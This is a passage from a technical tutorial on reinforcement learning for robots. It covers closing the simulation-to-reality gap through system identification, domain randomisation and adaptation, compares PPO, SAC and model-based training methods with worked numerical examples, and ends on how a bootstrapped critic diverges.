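a = Σ x(t)·[x(t+1) − u(t)] / Σ x(t)²

A physics simulator of a robot has no such formula, so the usual method is to replay recorded commands in the simulator, compare the simulated motions with the real ones, and adjust the parameters. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, did this for several legged robots. They hung each robot in the air and moved all its joints back and forth at a steadily rising frequency for 20 seconds or more, recording only the joint angles. Keeping the feet off the ground avoided contact forces they could not measure.

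They fitted four numbers per joint (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the measured angle) and one delay for the whole robot, or 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. An evolutionary search ran 4,096 simulations at a time with different values, then drew new values around those that matched best. This took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

Such a fit cannot determine every parameter, because multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and the gains of its motor controller by the same number gives the same motion. The team therefore took the gains as known. The fitted values can also differ from the physical ones. For one hip joint of a robot called Tytan, the fit gave about four times the inertia expected from the motor, probably because it also compensated for errors in the modelled weight of the leg. A value fitted this way may be wrong in another simulator.

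The team then trained three walking policies for the quadruped ANYmal with the same reward. The policy trained without an actuator model failed to walk forwards, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy trained on the fitted model and the one trained with an actuator network, a method described below that needs more data, both walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The experiment shows that some actuator model was necessary, but with only one policy of each kind, it cannot show which of the two models is better.

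The team also reports that ANYmal used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance travelled than in earlier work. The comparison spans two generations of the robot with different controllers, so the better simulator may account for only part of the saving.

### The errors that matter most

| Source of error | Common simplification | Typical result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Joints move at the slightest force | Small commands have no effect |
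| Actuator response | The motor delivers the requested torque at once | Fast movements come late or too weak |
| Delay | Measurements and commands arrive immediately | The plant overshoots and oscillates |
| Sensor noise | Independent random errors of fixed size | The policy reacts to drift or correlated errors |
| Contact | Rigid bodies touch at a few points | Objects slip or the grip is unstable |

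Static friction, the force needed to start a joint moving, is easy to overlook. If the example plant's actuator ignores commands smaller than 0.1, the rule u = −0.794x has no effect when the state is within 0.126 of the target. The state then cycles between about 0.05 and 0.15 instead of settling. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in a simulation that varied many parameters but left out static friction. The real robot walked on flat ground but failed on stairs. They traced the problem to unusually high joint friction and added it to the simulation.

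Errors in the actuator model matter most near the limits of the hardware. In Bjelonic's running tests, ANYmal reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality, because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. The fit did not include that limit, though it did include delay, which was 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan.

Errors in modeling contact are the hardest to fix by measuring more carefully, because real surfaces deform and their friction changes with speed, wear and moisture. For walking, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) treats errors in the model of the robot's own dynamics as a primary source of the gap between simulation and reality, so it recommends identifying the masses and inertias first.

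### How much error the example plant tolerates

With the gain K = 0.794, tuned for a = 1.2, the closed loop becomes unstable once the true a exceeds 1.794, because a − K is then above 1. This leaves a generous margin for error in the model, but a heavier penalty on effort shrinks it. A very heavy penalty lowers the gain to about 0.367, and the loop then becomes unstable once a exceeds 1.367.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. The true a is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and the objective weights effort 1,000 times as heavily as distance. The best gain for the estimate is 0.0424. With that gain, the real state grows by a factor of 1.0076 at each step, so an error of less than 4 per cent in the model makes the loop unstable.

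Such failures can also develop slowly. With K = 0.794 and a = 1.8, the state grows by only 0.6 per cent a step and takes about 100 steps to double, so a short hardware test would probably miss the failure.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of the plant. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, and the policy has to do well on average. For the example plant, this means choosing K to minimise the average of the cost J(K) over the possible values of a. If a is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average is

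½·(1 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²) + ½·(1 + K²)/(1 − (1.8 − K)²)

It is finite only for K between 0.8 and 2.2, where the loop is stable for both plants. The minimum is at about K = 1.23.

| Gain | Cost if a = 1.2 | Cost if a = 1.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.794, best for a = 1.2 | 1.95 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.23, best on average | 2.52 | 3.72 | 3.12 |
| 1.402, best for a = 1.8 | 3.09 | 3.52 | 3.31 |

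If the real plant has a = 1.2, randomisation has raised the cost from 1.95 to 2.52, or by 29 per cent. This increase comes with the added robustness, and better identification reduces it by narrowing the range of a. If measurements had narrowed a down to between 1.0 and 1.4, and training used those two values equally, the best gain would be about 0.865, and the cost at a = 1.2 would rise by less than 1 per cent.

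A range can also be too wide for any single gain to stabilise every plant in it. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) has to assume that at least one gain stabilises every plant in the distribution. In the example, such a gain exists only if the largest and smallest a differ by less than 2.

Randomisation protects only against the errors it includes. Suppose the measurement reaches the controller one step late, so that u(t) = −K·x(t−1). With a = 1.2, the loop is then stable only for K between 0.2 and 1.

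| Condition | K = 0.794 | K = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.8, no delay | Grows by 0.6% a step | Shrinks by 43% a step |
| a = 1.2, one step of delay | Shrinks by 11% a step on average | Grows by 11% a step on average |
| a = 1.2, sensor noise of variance σ² | State varies with variance 0.75σ² | State varies with variance 1.51σ² |

The gain that is robust to errors in a makes the system unstable when there is a single step of delay, and it also doubles the effect of sensor noise. Randomising the delay as well would restrict K to the narrow range between 0.8 and 1, where every combination of a and delay is stable but some settle slowly. A team that varies the masses but not the delay can make the real robot perform worse.

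Fujinami and colleagues studied how wide the range should be when it is based on data. They compared three ways of using an estimated linear model: trusting the estimate, minimising the average cost over plants near it, and minimising the largest excess over the best possible cost. They proved that averaging eventually improves with more data at the best possible rate, provided the range shrinks as the estimate improves. In a simulated plant with three state variables, averaging also needed fewer experiments than trusting the estimate to produce a stable loop. Their theory does not yet explain why it needed fewer. It also assumes that the model has the right form, but a robot simulator usually leaves something out.

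Their search method can get stuck at a gain that doesn't stabilise every plant. A plant that the current gain fails to stabilise has an infinite cost and no usable gradient, so the method skips it. In the example, a search starting from K = 0.794 would skip a = 1.8 and stop, because that gain is already the best for a = 1.2. The best gain for the midpoint a = 1.5, K = 1.09, stabilises both plants, so a search starting there can improve. Fujinami and colleagues start from the centre of the distribution in this way.

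Teams differ in how much they randomise. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, write that heavy randomisation makes walking policies overcautious and has given way to careful identification. Bjelonic's team did not randomise the dynamics, although they still varied the ground friction and pushed the robot. Figure used broad randomisation, together with a fast torque controller on the robot to correct motor errors, and showed ten humanoids walking with the same network. Even with careful identification, a company with many robots has a reason to randomise, because no two robots are identical. It seems sensible to measure whatever stays fixed and randomise what differs between robots or changes from day to day.

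### Learning what the simulator leaves out

When a model has the wrong form, no choice of parameters makes it fit. An actuator network replaces the motor equations with a neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its recent positions and commands. The original 2019 version needed about four minutes of data from a robot with torque sensors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fits actuator models from joint motion alone, so it needs neither torque sensors nor a test stand. It uses a simulator that can compute how each parameter affects the resulting motion.

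A residual model is trained to predict only the simulator's errors and is used together with the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how Bauersfeld's team added a network to a conventional aerodynamic model to predict the forces on a fast quadrotor that the model missed. Another approach is to correct the actions. Christiano's team trained a policy in simulation, then learned which real action would produce the movement the simulator had predicted.

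Suppose the simulator of the example plant has a = 1.2 and the real plant has a = 1.8. The simulator predicts a next state of 1.2x + u, so the corrected action that brings the real plant to the same state is u − 0.6x. With u = −0.794x, the corrected action is −1.394x, and its gain of 1.394 is very close to the real plant's best gain of 1.402. The correction works only if the actuator is strong enough to apply it.

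### Adapting on the real plant

A policy with memory can also identify the plant it is controlling from recent measurements and actions. As shown earlier, one noise-free step of the example plant is enough to reveal a. The policy can therefore start with a cautious gain and then switch to the right one for that plant. If random pushes of variance σ² keep disturbing the plant with a = 1.2, switching lowers the long-run cost per step from 2.52σ² with the fixed gain to 1.95σ². Memory also helps when the range of plants is too wide for any fixed gain.

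*A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotic Manipulation* describes an early success in which Peng and colleagues trained networks with memory on randomised dynamics, and a real arm then pushed objects well without calibration. Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method used in all of Hu's experiments, trains a separate network to infer the plant's properties from recent history. Both methods depend on randomisation, because training on only one plant does not reward a policy for learning to tell plants apart.

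A residual policy is a small correction, learned on the real plant, that is added to a fixed policy trained in simulation. In the example, the correction is the term −0.6x, so the search changes only that coefficient. *TRANSIC* applies this method to assembly tasks. People correct the robot as it works, and a second policy learns from their corrections.

Fine-tuning continues to train the whole policy on hardware, so it needs a starting policy that does not damage the plant. For a plant with a = 1.8, K = 0.794 would be a poor start, while the randomised gain of 1.23 is stable and fine-tuning can improve it.

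### Contact and compliance

Simulation has worked very well for training robots to walk, but Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that it works less well for many other tasks. Handling objects is harder because small errors in position or friction determine whether a grip holds. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) addresses this for a robot hand by simulating touch sensors, calibrating the relation between motor current and torque, and including uncertainty in the actuator model. *Direction Matters* (2026) uses simulation to learn only the direction in which to push. This direction depends on the shapes of the objects, which a simulator represents accurately, and hardly at all on the details of contact.

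Hardware can also compensate for the simulator's errors. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports a success rate of 94.1 per cent in simulation and 88 per cent on the real robot, with no further training. Although the success rates are close, objects slipped in 12 per cent of the real trials, compared with 3.4 per cent in simulation. The paper attributes the good transfer to the robot's softness, which is plausible, but the result includes no comparison with a rigid robot.

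Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, made that comparison with a gripper. The policy learned to pick up objects in a simulator with rigid bodies, and the experiment added mechanical compliance, or give, only on the real robot. With the table 6 mm higher than expected, the results were:

| Gripper | Lifted the object | Triggered a safety stop |
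|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

Pressing 6 mm too far produces 300 newtons with a stiff gripper that resists with 50 newtons per millimetre, but only 12 newtons with a compliant one that resists with 2. If each gripper had 30 trials, which would fit the percentages, the fall in safety stops is too large to put down to chance, while the gain in lifts is less certain. Even the compliant gripper failed more than a third of the time, so compliance does not replace a good estimate of the table's height.

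### Hand-built simulators, learned world models or real robots

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built to match real scenes to prevail over other approaches. Vedder argues that copying human demonstrations leaves robots unreliable, and that people cannot correct them by hand on every new task. Results in robot walking support this view, but most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with simple contacts.

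Even a good simulator can cause problems. Morgenstein and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker Apptronik, describe "simulator lock-in", in which a team has put so much work into matching one simulator that trying another is impractical. They also argue that accuracy can hinder learning. A robot explores by adding random offsets to its joint targets. If the robot doubles in every dimension, the stiffness needed to hold it up grows 16-fold by their estimate, but motor torque grows only 8-fold. The same random offset then uses twice the share of the available torque, and the motors soon reach their limits.

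For the humanoid Apollo, researchers first trained a policy in an easy simulator without delay, joint friction or torque limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in an accurate simulator to follow those poses, and it walked on the real robot without further training. This shows that the method can work, but training directly in the accurate simulator might also have worked.

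A learned world model predicts the next state from recorded experience, using few or no equations written by an engineer. It can capture effects that nobody thought to model, such as the behaviour of a cable or a worn gearbox. Bjelonic and colleagues describe DayDreamer as learning a model of a robot's dynamics from scratch and continuing to update it from real trials. But a learned model is reliable only near its training data, and training pushes the policy towards states where the model is too optimistic. A hand-built simulator also has faults that a policy can exploit, but it still approximately conserves energy in states no robot has visited.

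The two approaches are starting to merge. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes using generative models to turn a real task into a simulation, then varying the objects, lighting and physics. The company reports that policies trained with no real-world data worked on several kinds of robot. The method still needs real data at an earlier stage, because the simulations come from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations.

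Training on the real plant removes the sim-to-real gap. It is practical when the plant produces data quickly and bad actions do not damage it. Scomparin (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning with online training for large-scale facilities*, trained controllers to damp sideways oscillations of the electron beam in a particle accelerator in Karlsruhe. Collecting enough data took 0.076 seconds on the machine, compared with 17.6 seconds in simulation. Every training run produced a working controller, and many outperformed the conventional one. On a harder instability, both the learned and the conventional controller worked only over a limited range of beam currents, which suggests that the limit comes from the plant. A walking robot produces far less data per second and breaks when it falls, so for now it must do most of its learning in simulation.

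## Training the controller

Training adjusts the numbers in a policy, a little at a time, until the return stops improving. For the example plant with a = 1.2 and cost x² + u², the policy has only one number, the gain K, and the simplest method is gradient descent. It finds the slope of the cost at the current K and moves K downhill in proportion:

K ← K − η·dJ/dK

The factor η is the step size. At K = 1, differentiating the formula for J(K) gives a slope of 1.215. With η = 0.1, the new gain is 0.878 and the cost falls from 2.083 to 1.976. After two more steps K is 0.803, and the cost is within 0.001 of the minimum.

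With η = 1, the update sets K to −0.215. The controller then pushes the state away from the target, and the loop multiplies the state by 1.415 at every step, so the true cost is infinite. A program that estimates the cost from ten-step trials starting at x = 1 gets about 1,080, with a slope of about −12,700, so its next update moves K to about +12,700.

The slope at K = 1 was correct, but it describes the cost only near K = 1, and the loop becomes unstable at K = 0.2. Nobody knows where the corresponding boundary is for a network with a million parameters, so training methods limit how far the policy, or the critic that guides it, can change in one update.

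### Estimating the slope from trials

Differentiating J(K) requires knowing a. A policy gradient method estimates the slope from trials instead. The policy acts partly at random, and the method makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The advantage A(s, a) measures "better than expected". It is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses. Without discounting, the gradient of the return is

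∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s)·A(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of a run. The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the policy's numbers to make action a more likely.

Suppose K = 1, x = 1, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its first action, −1, and no noise to later actions. A first action of −0.9 leads to a total cost of 1.998, and −1.1 leads to 2.231. The average cost over all the noise is 2.114, so the advantages are +0.117 and −0.117. For this policy, the derivative of log π with respect to K is −(u + Kx)·x/0.1², which is −10 for the first action and +10 for the second. Multiplying the advantage by the derivative gives −1.167 in both trials, which indicates that the return rises as K falls.

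Without noise, the later states of the run would be 0.2, 0.04 and so on. Adding noise to the action in each of those states gives the same term multiplied by x². The total is −1.167 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.0016 + …) = −1.215, which is the slope found above with its sign reversed, because return is negative cost. A real program adds noise at every step and can only estimate the advantage, so it has to average over thousands of steps to get a usable slope.

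### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, turns this estimate into a training loop:

1. Run the current policy in N copies of the simulator for T steps each, and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Compute how far each step beat the critic's prediction, δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)), and combine these into an advantage estimate, Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …
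3. Go through the data several times in small batches, changing the policy to increase the clipped objective below and the critic to predict the returns better.
4. Discard the data and start again.

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's prediction one step ahead, so it inherits the critic's errors. At λ = 1, it relies on all the recorded rewards up to the end of the segment, which have more random variation.

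The clipped objective is the average over the data of

min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

Here ρ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an action with a positive advantage becomes more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or one with a negative advantage becomes less than 0.8 times as likely. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for changes in the wrong direction.

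In the worked example, the actions −0.9 and −1.1 both reach their clipping limits when K has fallen by about 0.02, whereas the gradient step with η = 1 moved K by 1.215. The clip does not strictly limit the change in K, because at x = 0.2 the same change alters the action only a fifth as much, so data from that state can keep moving K until it has changed by about 0.1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, below zero because training left the policy far worse than random on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Penalizing changes to the policy instead gave at most 0.74.

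PPO is stable and easy to tune, but it needs new data for every round of training, so it is a sensible first choice when simulation is fast and the robot has few joints, but a poor choice for learning on hardware.

### Soft actor-critic

An off-policy method can learn from data that earlier versions of the policy collected. It stores every transition, meaning a state, an action, the reward and the next state, in a replay buffer, and draws random batches from it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), in the form that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) gave it in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, also rewards the policy for acting randomly. Its objective is

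E[ Σ γᵗ·( r(t) + α·H(π) ) ]

where the entropy H(π) = −E[log π(a|s)] measures how widely the policy spreads its actions, and the temperature α sets what that spread is worth. For the example plant, the best policy under this objective still has an average action of −0.794x. It adds Gaussian noise with variance α/(2(1 + P)), where P = 1.952, so α = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.13. On plants with several good ways to act, the bonus also keeps the policy from settling on one too early.

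Each update draws a batch from the buffer and makes four changes:

1. **Critics.** Two networks, Q₁ and Q₂, move towards the target y = r + γ·[ min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)(s′, a′) − α·log π(a′|s′) ]. The action a′ is a new sample from the current policy, which is why old data remains usable.
2. **Policy.** The policy changes to reduce α·log π(a|s) − min(Q₁, Q₂)(s, a), so it shifts towards actions the critics rate highly while staying random.
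3. **Temperature.** α rises if the policy's entropy is below a chosen target and falls if it is above.
4. **Target networks.** Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slow-moving averages of the critics. They move a small fraction of the way towards Q₁ and Q₂.

A policy that maximises a critic's output will find the actions whose value the critic overestimates, and taking the smaller of two estimates counters this bias. The critics also learn from targets that depend on their own predictions, so their errors can compound without the slow averages.

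Because the temperature adjusts itself, nobody has to retune it when the scale of the reward changes.

Reusing data made it practical to learn on a real robot. Haarnoja and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in 160,000 time steps, or about two hours, with no simulator. Because of hardware delays, they gave the policy the last five observations and actions along with the current observation. They also had to penalize pitching too far and extending the front legs under the body, the most common failures that required a person to reset the robot. The policy was trained on flat ground, but it also walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. The team credits the entropy bonus for this, but did not train a version without it on the robot.

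A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve to a set position in 20 hours from camera images, or in 3 hours when it was given the valve's position directly. Earlier work with PPO took 7.4 hours on the task without images.

SAC needs more computation per sample than PPO and has more parts that can fail. It suits plants where samples are hard to collect. With some changes described below, it also suits fast simulators.

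### Planning with a learned model

Model-based methods learn to predict what the plant will do and use the predictions to choose or practise actions. PO4AO, the telescope controller described earlier, is one of them. For robots and other plants with many measurements, predicting every future measurement is difficult and often unnecessary. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) compresses the measurements into a shorter list of numbers, z, and predicts only how z changes. It trains its networks together to predict the next z, the reward and the return, so that z keeps the information that matters for control.

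The controller then plans at every step, as MPC does:

1. It samples many action sequences of length H, most from a Gaussian distribution and some from a learned policy.
2. It runs the model on each sequence and scores it by the predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of everything afterwards: r̂(0) + γ·r̂(1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r̂(H−1) + γᴴ·Q(z(H), a(H)).
3. It moves the centre and spread of the distribution towards the best-scoring sequences, and repeats.
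4. It applies the first action, measures the plant and plans again, starting from the previous plan shifted by one step.

The critic's term lets a short plan take the distant future into account. Without it, the example plant with cost x² + 100u² needed a plan covering eight future states to keep the loop stable. If the plan ends with the optimal future cost, 47.1·x², one step of lookahead gives the optimal gain of 0.384. Even if the critic underestimates that cost by half, one step gives K = 0.229, which keeps the loop stable.

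Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It needed fewer samples than SAC and the model-based method Dreamer, even though SAC's settings were tuned for each task. A model pretrained on 70 tasks and then trained on ten new ones for 20,000 steps each scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch.

They also trained single models on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million stored transitions. The training times below are for one RTX 3090 graphics card and exclude the time spent training the 240 separate controllers that produced the data.

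| Parameters | Days of training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 | 70.6 |

The model in the last row needs almost three times the resources of the one above it and gains 2.6 points, so the 48-million-parameter model is the better choice for most purposes.

Dreamer uses its model for practice instead of planning. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the model learns a compact state from images or other measurements, and checks that it has kept enough information by reconstructing them. Training then starts from recorded states, lets the policy act inside the model for 16 steps, and improves the policy and critic on these imagined runs. The critic's training target blends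 predicted rewards with its own estimates:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·[ (1 − λ)·V(s(t+1)) + λ·R(t+1) ]

With γ = 0.997, about 95 per cent of the total discount weight lies beyond the 16 imagined steps, so the result depends heavily on the critic. The policy acts on the real plant without planning, so Dreamer takes less computation to run than TD-MPC2.

Rewards vary enormously in size between tasks, so Dreamer rescales them. For example, it compresses large numbers with the function sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1) and divides large returns by their typical range. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), reports that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Dreamer was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a curriculum.

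Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 performed much better than Dreamer on difficult continuous control tasks, such as simulated dogs and fine manipulation, and about equally well on simpler tasks with image input. They report that Dreamer gets strong results with discrete actions, which TD-MPC2 doesn't handle. Both methods need extra computation to train the model. This is worthwhile when collecting a sample takes much longer than learning from it, as on hardware or in a slow simulator that renders images.

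### Thousands of simulations at once

Simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot on one graphics card made it possible to produce samples quickly. PPO uses data inefficiently, but that then mattered much less than its stability. It became the standard method for training robots in simulation, and the only method in several popular software libraries. Off-policy methods were slower because they made so many updates for each new sample.

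Humanoids and robot hands shifted the balance again. They have more joints to explore, and contact is slow to simulate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, adapted SAC to this situation with four changes:

- 1,024 simulations run in parallel.
- The replay buffer holds 10 million transitions instead of the usual 1 million.
- The policy and critic networks have 2.5 million parameters each, about five to twelve times the usual size.
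- Training makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, each on a batch of 2,048.

Under these settings, training uses each transition about four times on average. When Kim and colleagues ran a single simulation, with one update per transition on batches of 512, training used each transition about 512 times. Fewer, larger updates make better use of a graphics card. Large critics are prone to diverging, so FlashSAC also limits the size of the networks' weights and internal signals.

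FlashSAC also changes exploration. Independent noise at every step largely cancels out, so FlashSAC holds each random offset for several steps, usually a few and occasionally many. Without this, training was slower and final scores were lower.

On 15 simpler tasks with robot arms and four-legged robots, FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO. On ten tasks with humanoids and dexterous hands, it did clearly better, although PPO used four times as many samples and about three times as much computation. One likely reason is that FlashSAC's stored data was more varied. For a robot hand turning a cube, a million stored transitions covered a much wider range of positions and actions than a million from the final policy alone.

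The team then trained the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid with FlashSAC and with PPO, using the same reward and domain randomisation. With FlashSAC, the robot walked on real flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, compared with 3 hours for PPO, and climbed real stairs after 4 hours, compared with nearly 20.

### A walking humanoid in 15 minutes

In December 2025, Seo and colleagues published a recipe that trains a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. It works with two off-policy methods, FastSAC and FastTD3. FastSAC is SAC adapted to thousands of simulations. FastTD3 has no entropy bonus and explores by adding noise of a preset size to an otherwise deterministic policy.

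Earlier attempts with FastSAC had been unstable. The algorithm stayed mostly the same, and the improvement came from its settings.

| Setting for FastSAC | Value | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Up to about 8,000 | Larger batches consistently helped |
| Critic target | Average of two critics | Better than taking the smaller |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | On | Steadier on robots with many joints |
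| Discount factor | 0.97 | Better than higher values for walking |
| Largest standard deviation of the action noise | 1.0 | The common limit of 7.4 sometimes caused instability |
| Starting temperature α | 0.001 | A high start contributed to the same instability |
| Entropy target | 0 | Adjusting α automatically beat every fixed value |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights | 0.001 | An earlier value of 0.1 was too strong |
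| Learning rate | 0.0003 | No comparison given |

The recipe also limits each joint's action to the distance between its default position and its mechanical limit. These action limits helped at first, but training was stable without them once the other settings were right. The team suggests removing them if a robot cannot produce enough torque.

The robot trains on flat and rough ground, with random masses, friction, motor gains and action delays. The commanded speed changes every ten seconds and is zero a fifth of the time, so the robot also learns to stand. Random pushes come every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in a harder version. The program adds mirror-image copies of the data, which encourages a symmetrical gait and speeds up learning.

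FastSAC and FastTD3 both learned to follow speed commands much faster than PPO on two humanoid robots, the G1 and the Booster T1. PPO did worst when the robots were pushed frequently. FastSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 in several of the tests, possibly because it learns how much to explore. The learning curves measure only how well the robots followed the commanded speed, not falls or energy use. The policies also worked on real G1 and T1 robots.

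Training a policy to copy whole-body human motion took more hardware, with four L40S graphics cards running 16,384 simulations. The off-policy methods matched or beat PPO at motion copying, and a FastSAC policy performed a dance of more than two minutes on the real G1. Increasing the number of simulations helped most on these tasks.

Seo and colleagues found that more updates per simulation step usually made training faster, while Kim and colleagues found that fewer updates did. These results are compatible because one simulation step across thousands of robots produces thousands of transitions, so even several updates per step are few relative to the amount of data. Kim's networks are also larger, so each update takes more computation and can achieve more. Designers therefore have to measure the best ratio of updates to simulation steps for each combination of network and simulator.

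The 15-minute figure excludes the time spent finding these settings and testing on the robot. Fast training matters most after a failed hardware test, when the team has to correct the simulator and train again. Training limits the team to two or three such corrections in a working day if each run takes 3 hours, but not if it takes 15 minutes.

### Curricula and demonstrations

A curriculum helps when the first policy is too poor to learn from the full task. On the example plant, where a = 1.2, K = 0 has an infinite cost, so gradient descent has no usable slope. If training starts with a = 0.9 instead, K = 0 is stable and has a cost of 5.26, and the search can reach the best gain for that plant, 0.538. This gain also stabilises the plant with a = 1.2, so the search can continue there to 0.794.

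Kim's stair-climbing policy trained on ten terrain levels, with steps from 0 to 23 centimetres high, and the program raised the level automatically. The real steps were 15 centimetres high, within the trained range, but their depth differed from anything in training. Seo's recipe uses rough ground from the start and applies the curriculum to the penalties instead. The method for deciding when to make the task harder needs its own test, as Bora's leg-lifting robot showed.

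Demonstrations can replace part of the early exploration. One method trains the policy to imitate them, then improves it with reinforcement learning. Hansen and colleagues cite VPT, which learned to play Minecraft this way from a large collection of human play. PPO can start from an imitation-trained policy, but its objective cannot use the demonstrations directly because they did not come from the current policy.

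An off-policy method can learn from demonstrations placed in its replay buffer before training. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) did this for its Dreamer baseline, then trained it as usual for 1,000 episodes. For Minesweeper, the demonstrations were only random play, and adding them changed little.

Skilled demonstrations can lack the variety that exploration provides, so a critic trained on them must estimate the effects of other actions without data. Recording some deviations and recoveries helps to supply that data.

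### Speed and sample efficiency in late 2026

The most recent speed result is *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), which modified FlashSAC to sample recent transitions more often than old ones and removed some of its stabilising parts where data were plentiful. It also used faster numerical code for PPO to make the time comparison fairer. The table lists training times for the G1.

| Source | Task | Graphics card | Method | Time |
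|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Flat and rough ground | RTX 4090 | FastSAC or FastTD3 | 15 min |
| Kim and colleagues | Flat ground | RTX 5090 | FlashSAC | 20 min |
| Kim and colleagues | Flat ground | RTX 5090 | PPO | 3 h |
| Wu and colleagues | Flat ground | A800 | WarpSAC | 35 min |
| Wu and colleagues | Flat ground | A800 | FlashSAC | 55 min |

Seo's time is the shortest, but only rows from the same team are comparable. FlashSAC took 20 minutes in one study and 55 in the other, and the two studies used different graphics cards, simulators and standards for when the robot counts as trained. WarpSAC is faster than FlashSAC under the same conditions, but nobody has yet published a matched comparison between WarpSAC and Seo's recipe.

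Walking may no longer be the most informative test, because on harder tasks the choice of method affects whether the robot learns the task at all, which matters more than saving a few minutes of training. A simulated G1 carrying a box succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time with WarpSAC, compared with 19.8 per cent with FlashSAC. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy shift exploration noise away from joints that need precision and towards those that matter less. Its final returns were about 1.8 times those of FastTD3 on a hard humanoid basketball task and about 3.5 times on a hard balancing task.

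No single method is the most sample-efficient. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents DR.Q, which borrows the prediction task from model-based methods but does not plan. DR.Q trains a network to predict a compact description of the next state, and gives that network's output to an ordinary policy and critic. It learns most often from recent transitions that the critic predicts badly. Across 73 simulated tasks, it matched or beat TD-MPC2 and two strong model-free methods, SimbaV2 and MR.Q.

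Kim and colleagues report that FlashSAC also beat those three methods on tasks with a single simulation. Wu and colleagues report a further 4.5 per cent gain over FlashSAC, averaged over the course of training on nine tasks. Neither team compared its method with DR.Q. The best model-free methods have therefore caught up with TD-MPC2 on these benchmarks, and scarce samples alone no longer make a learned model the obvious choice.

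## Recognising and repairing unstable training

The fast off-policy methods described above train a critic on targets that include its own predictions. This practice, called bootstrapping, can make the predictions grow without limit, even when every true value is zero.

### How a critic diverges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the standard example in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero. The critic has a single weight w, and the two states have features 1 and 2, so it predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The correct weight is zero.

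When the program updates state 1, the target is the reward plus the discounted prediction for state 2, or 0 + γ·2w. With step size α, the update is

w ← w + α·(2γw − w) = [1 + α·(2γ − 1)]·w

The prediction for state 1 and its target both depend on the weight w, so raising the prediction raises the target by almost twice as much. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8 per cent per update and about 11,500-fold in 100 updates.

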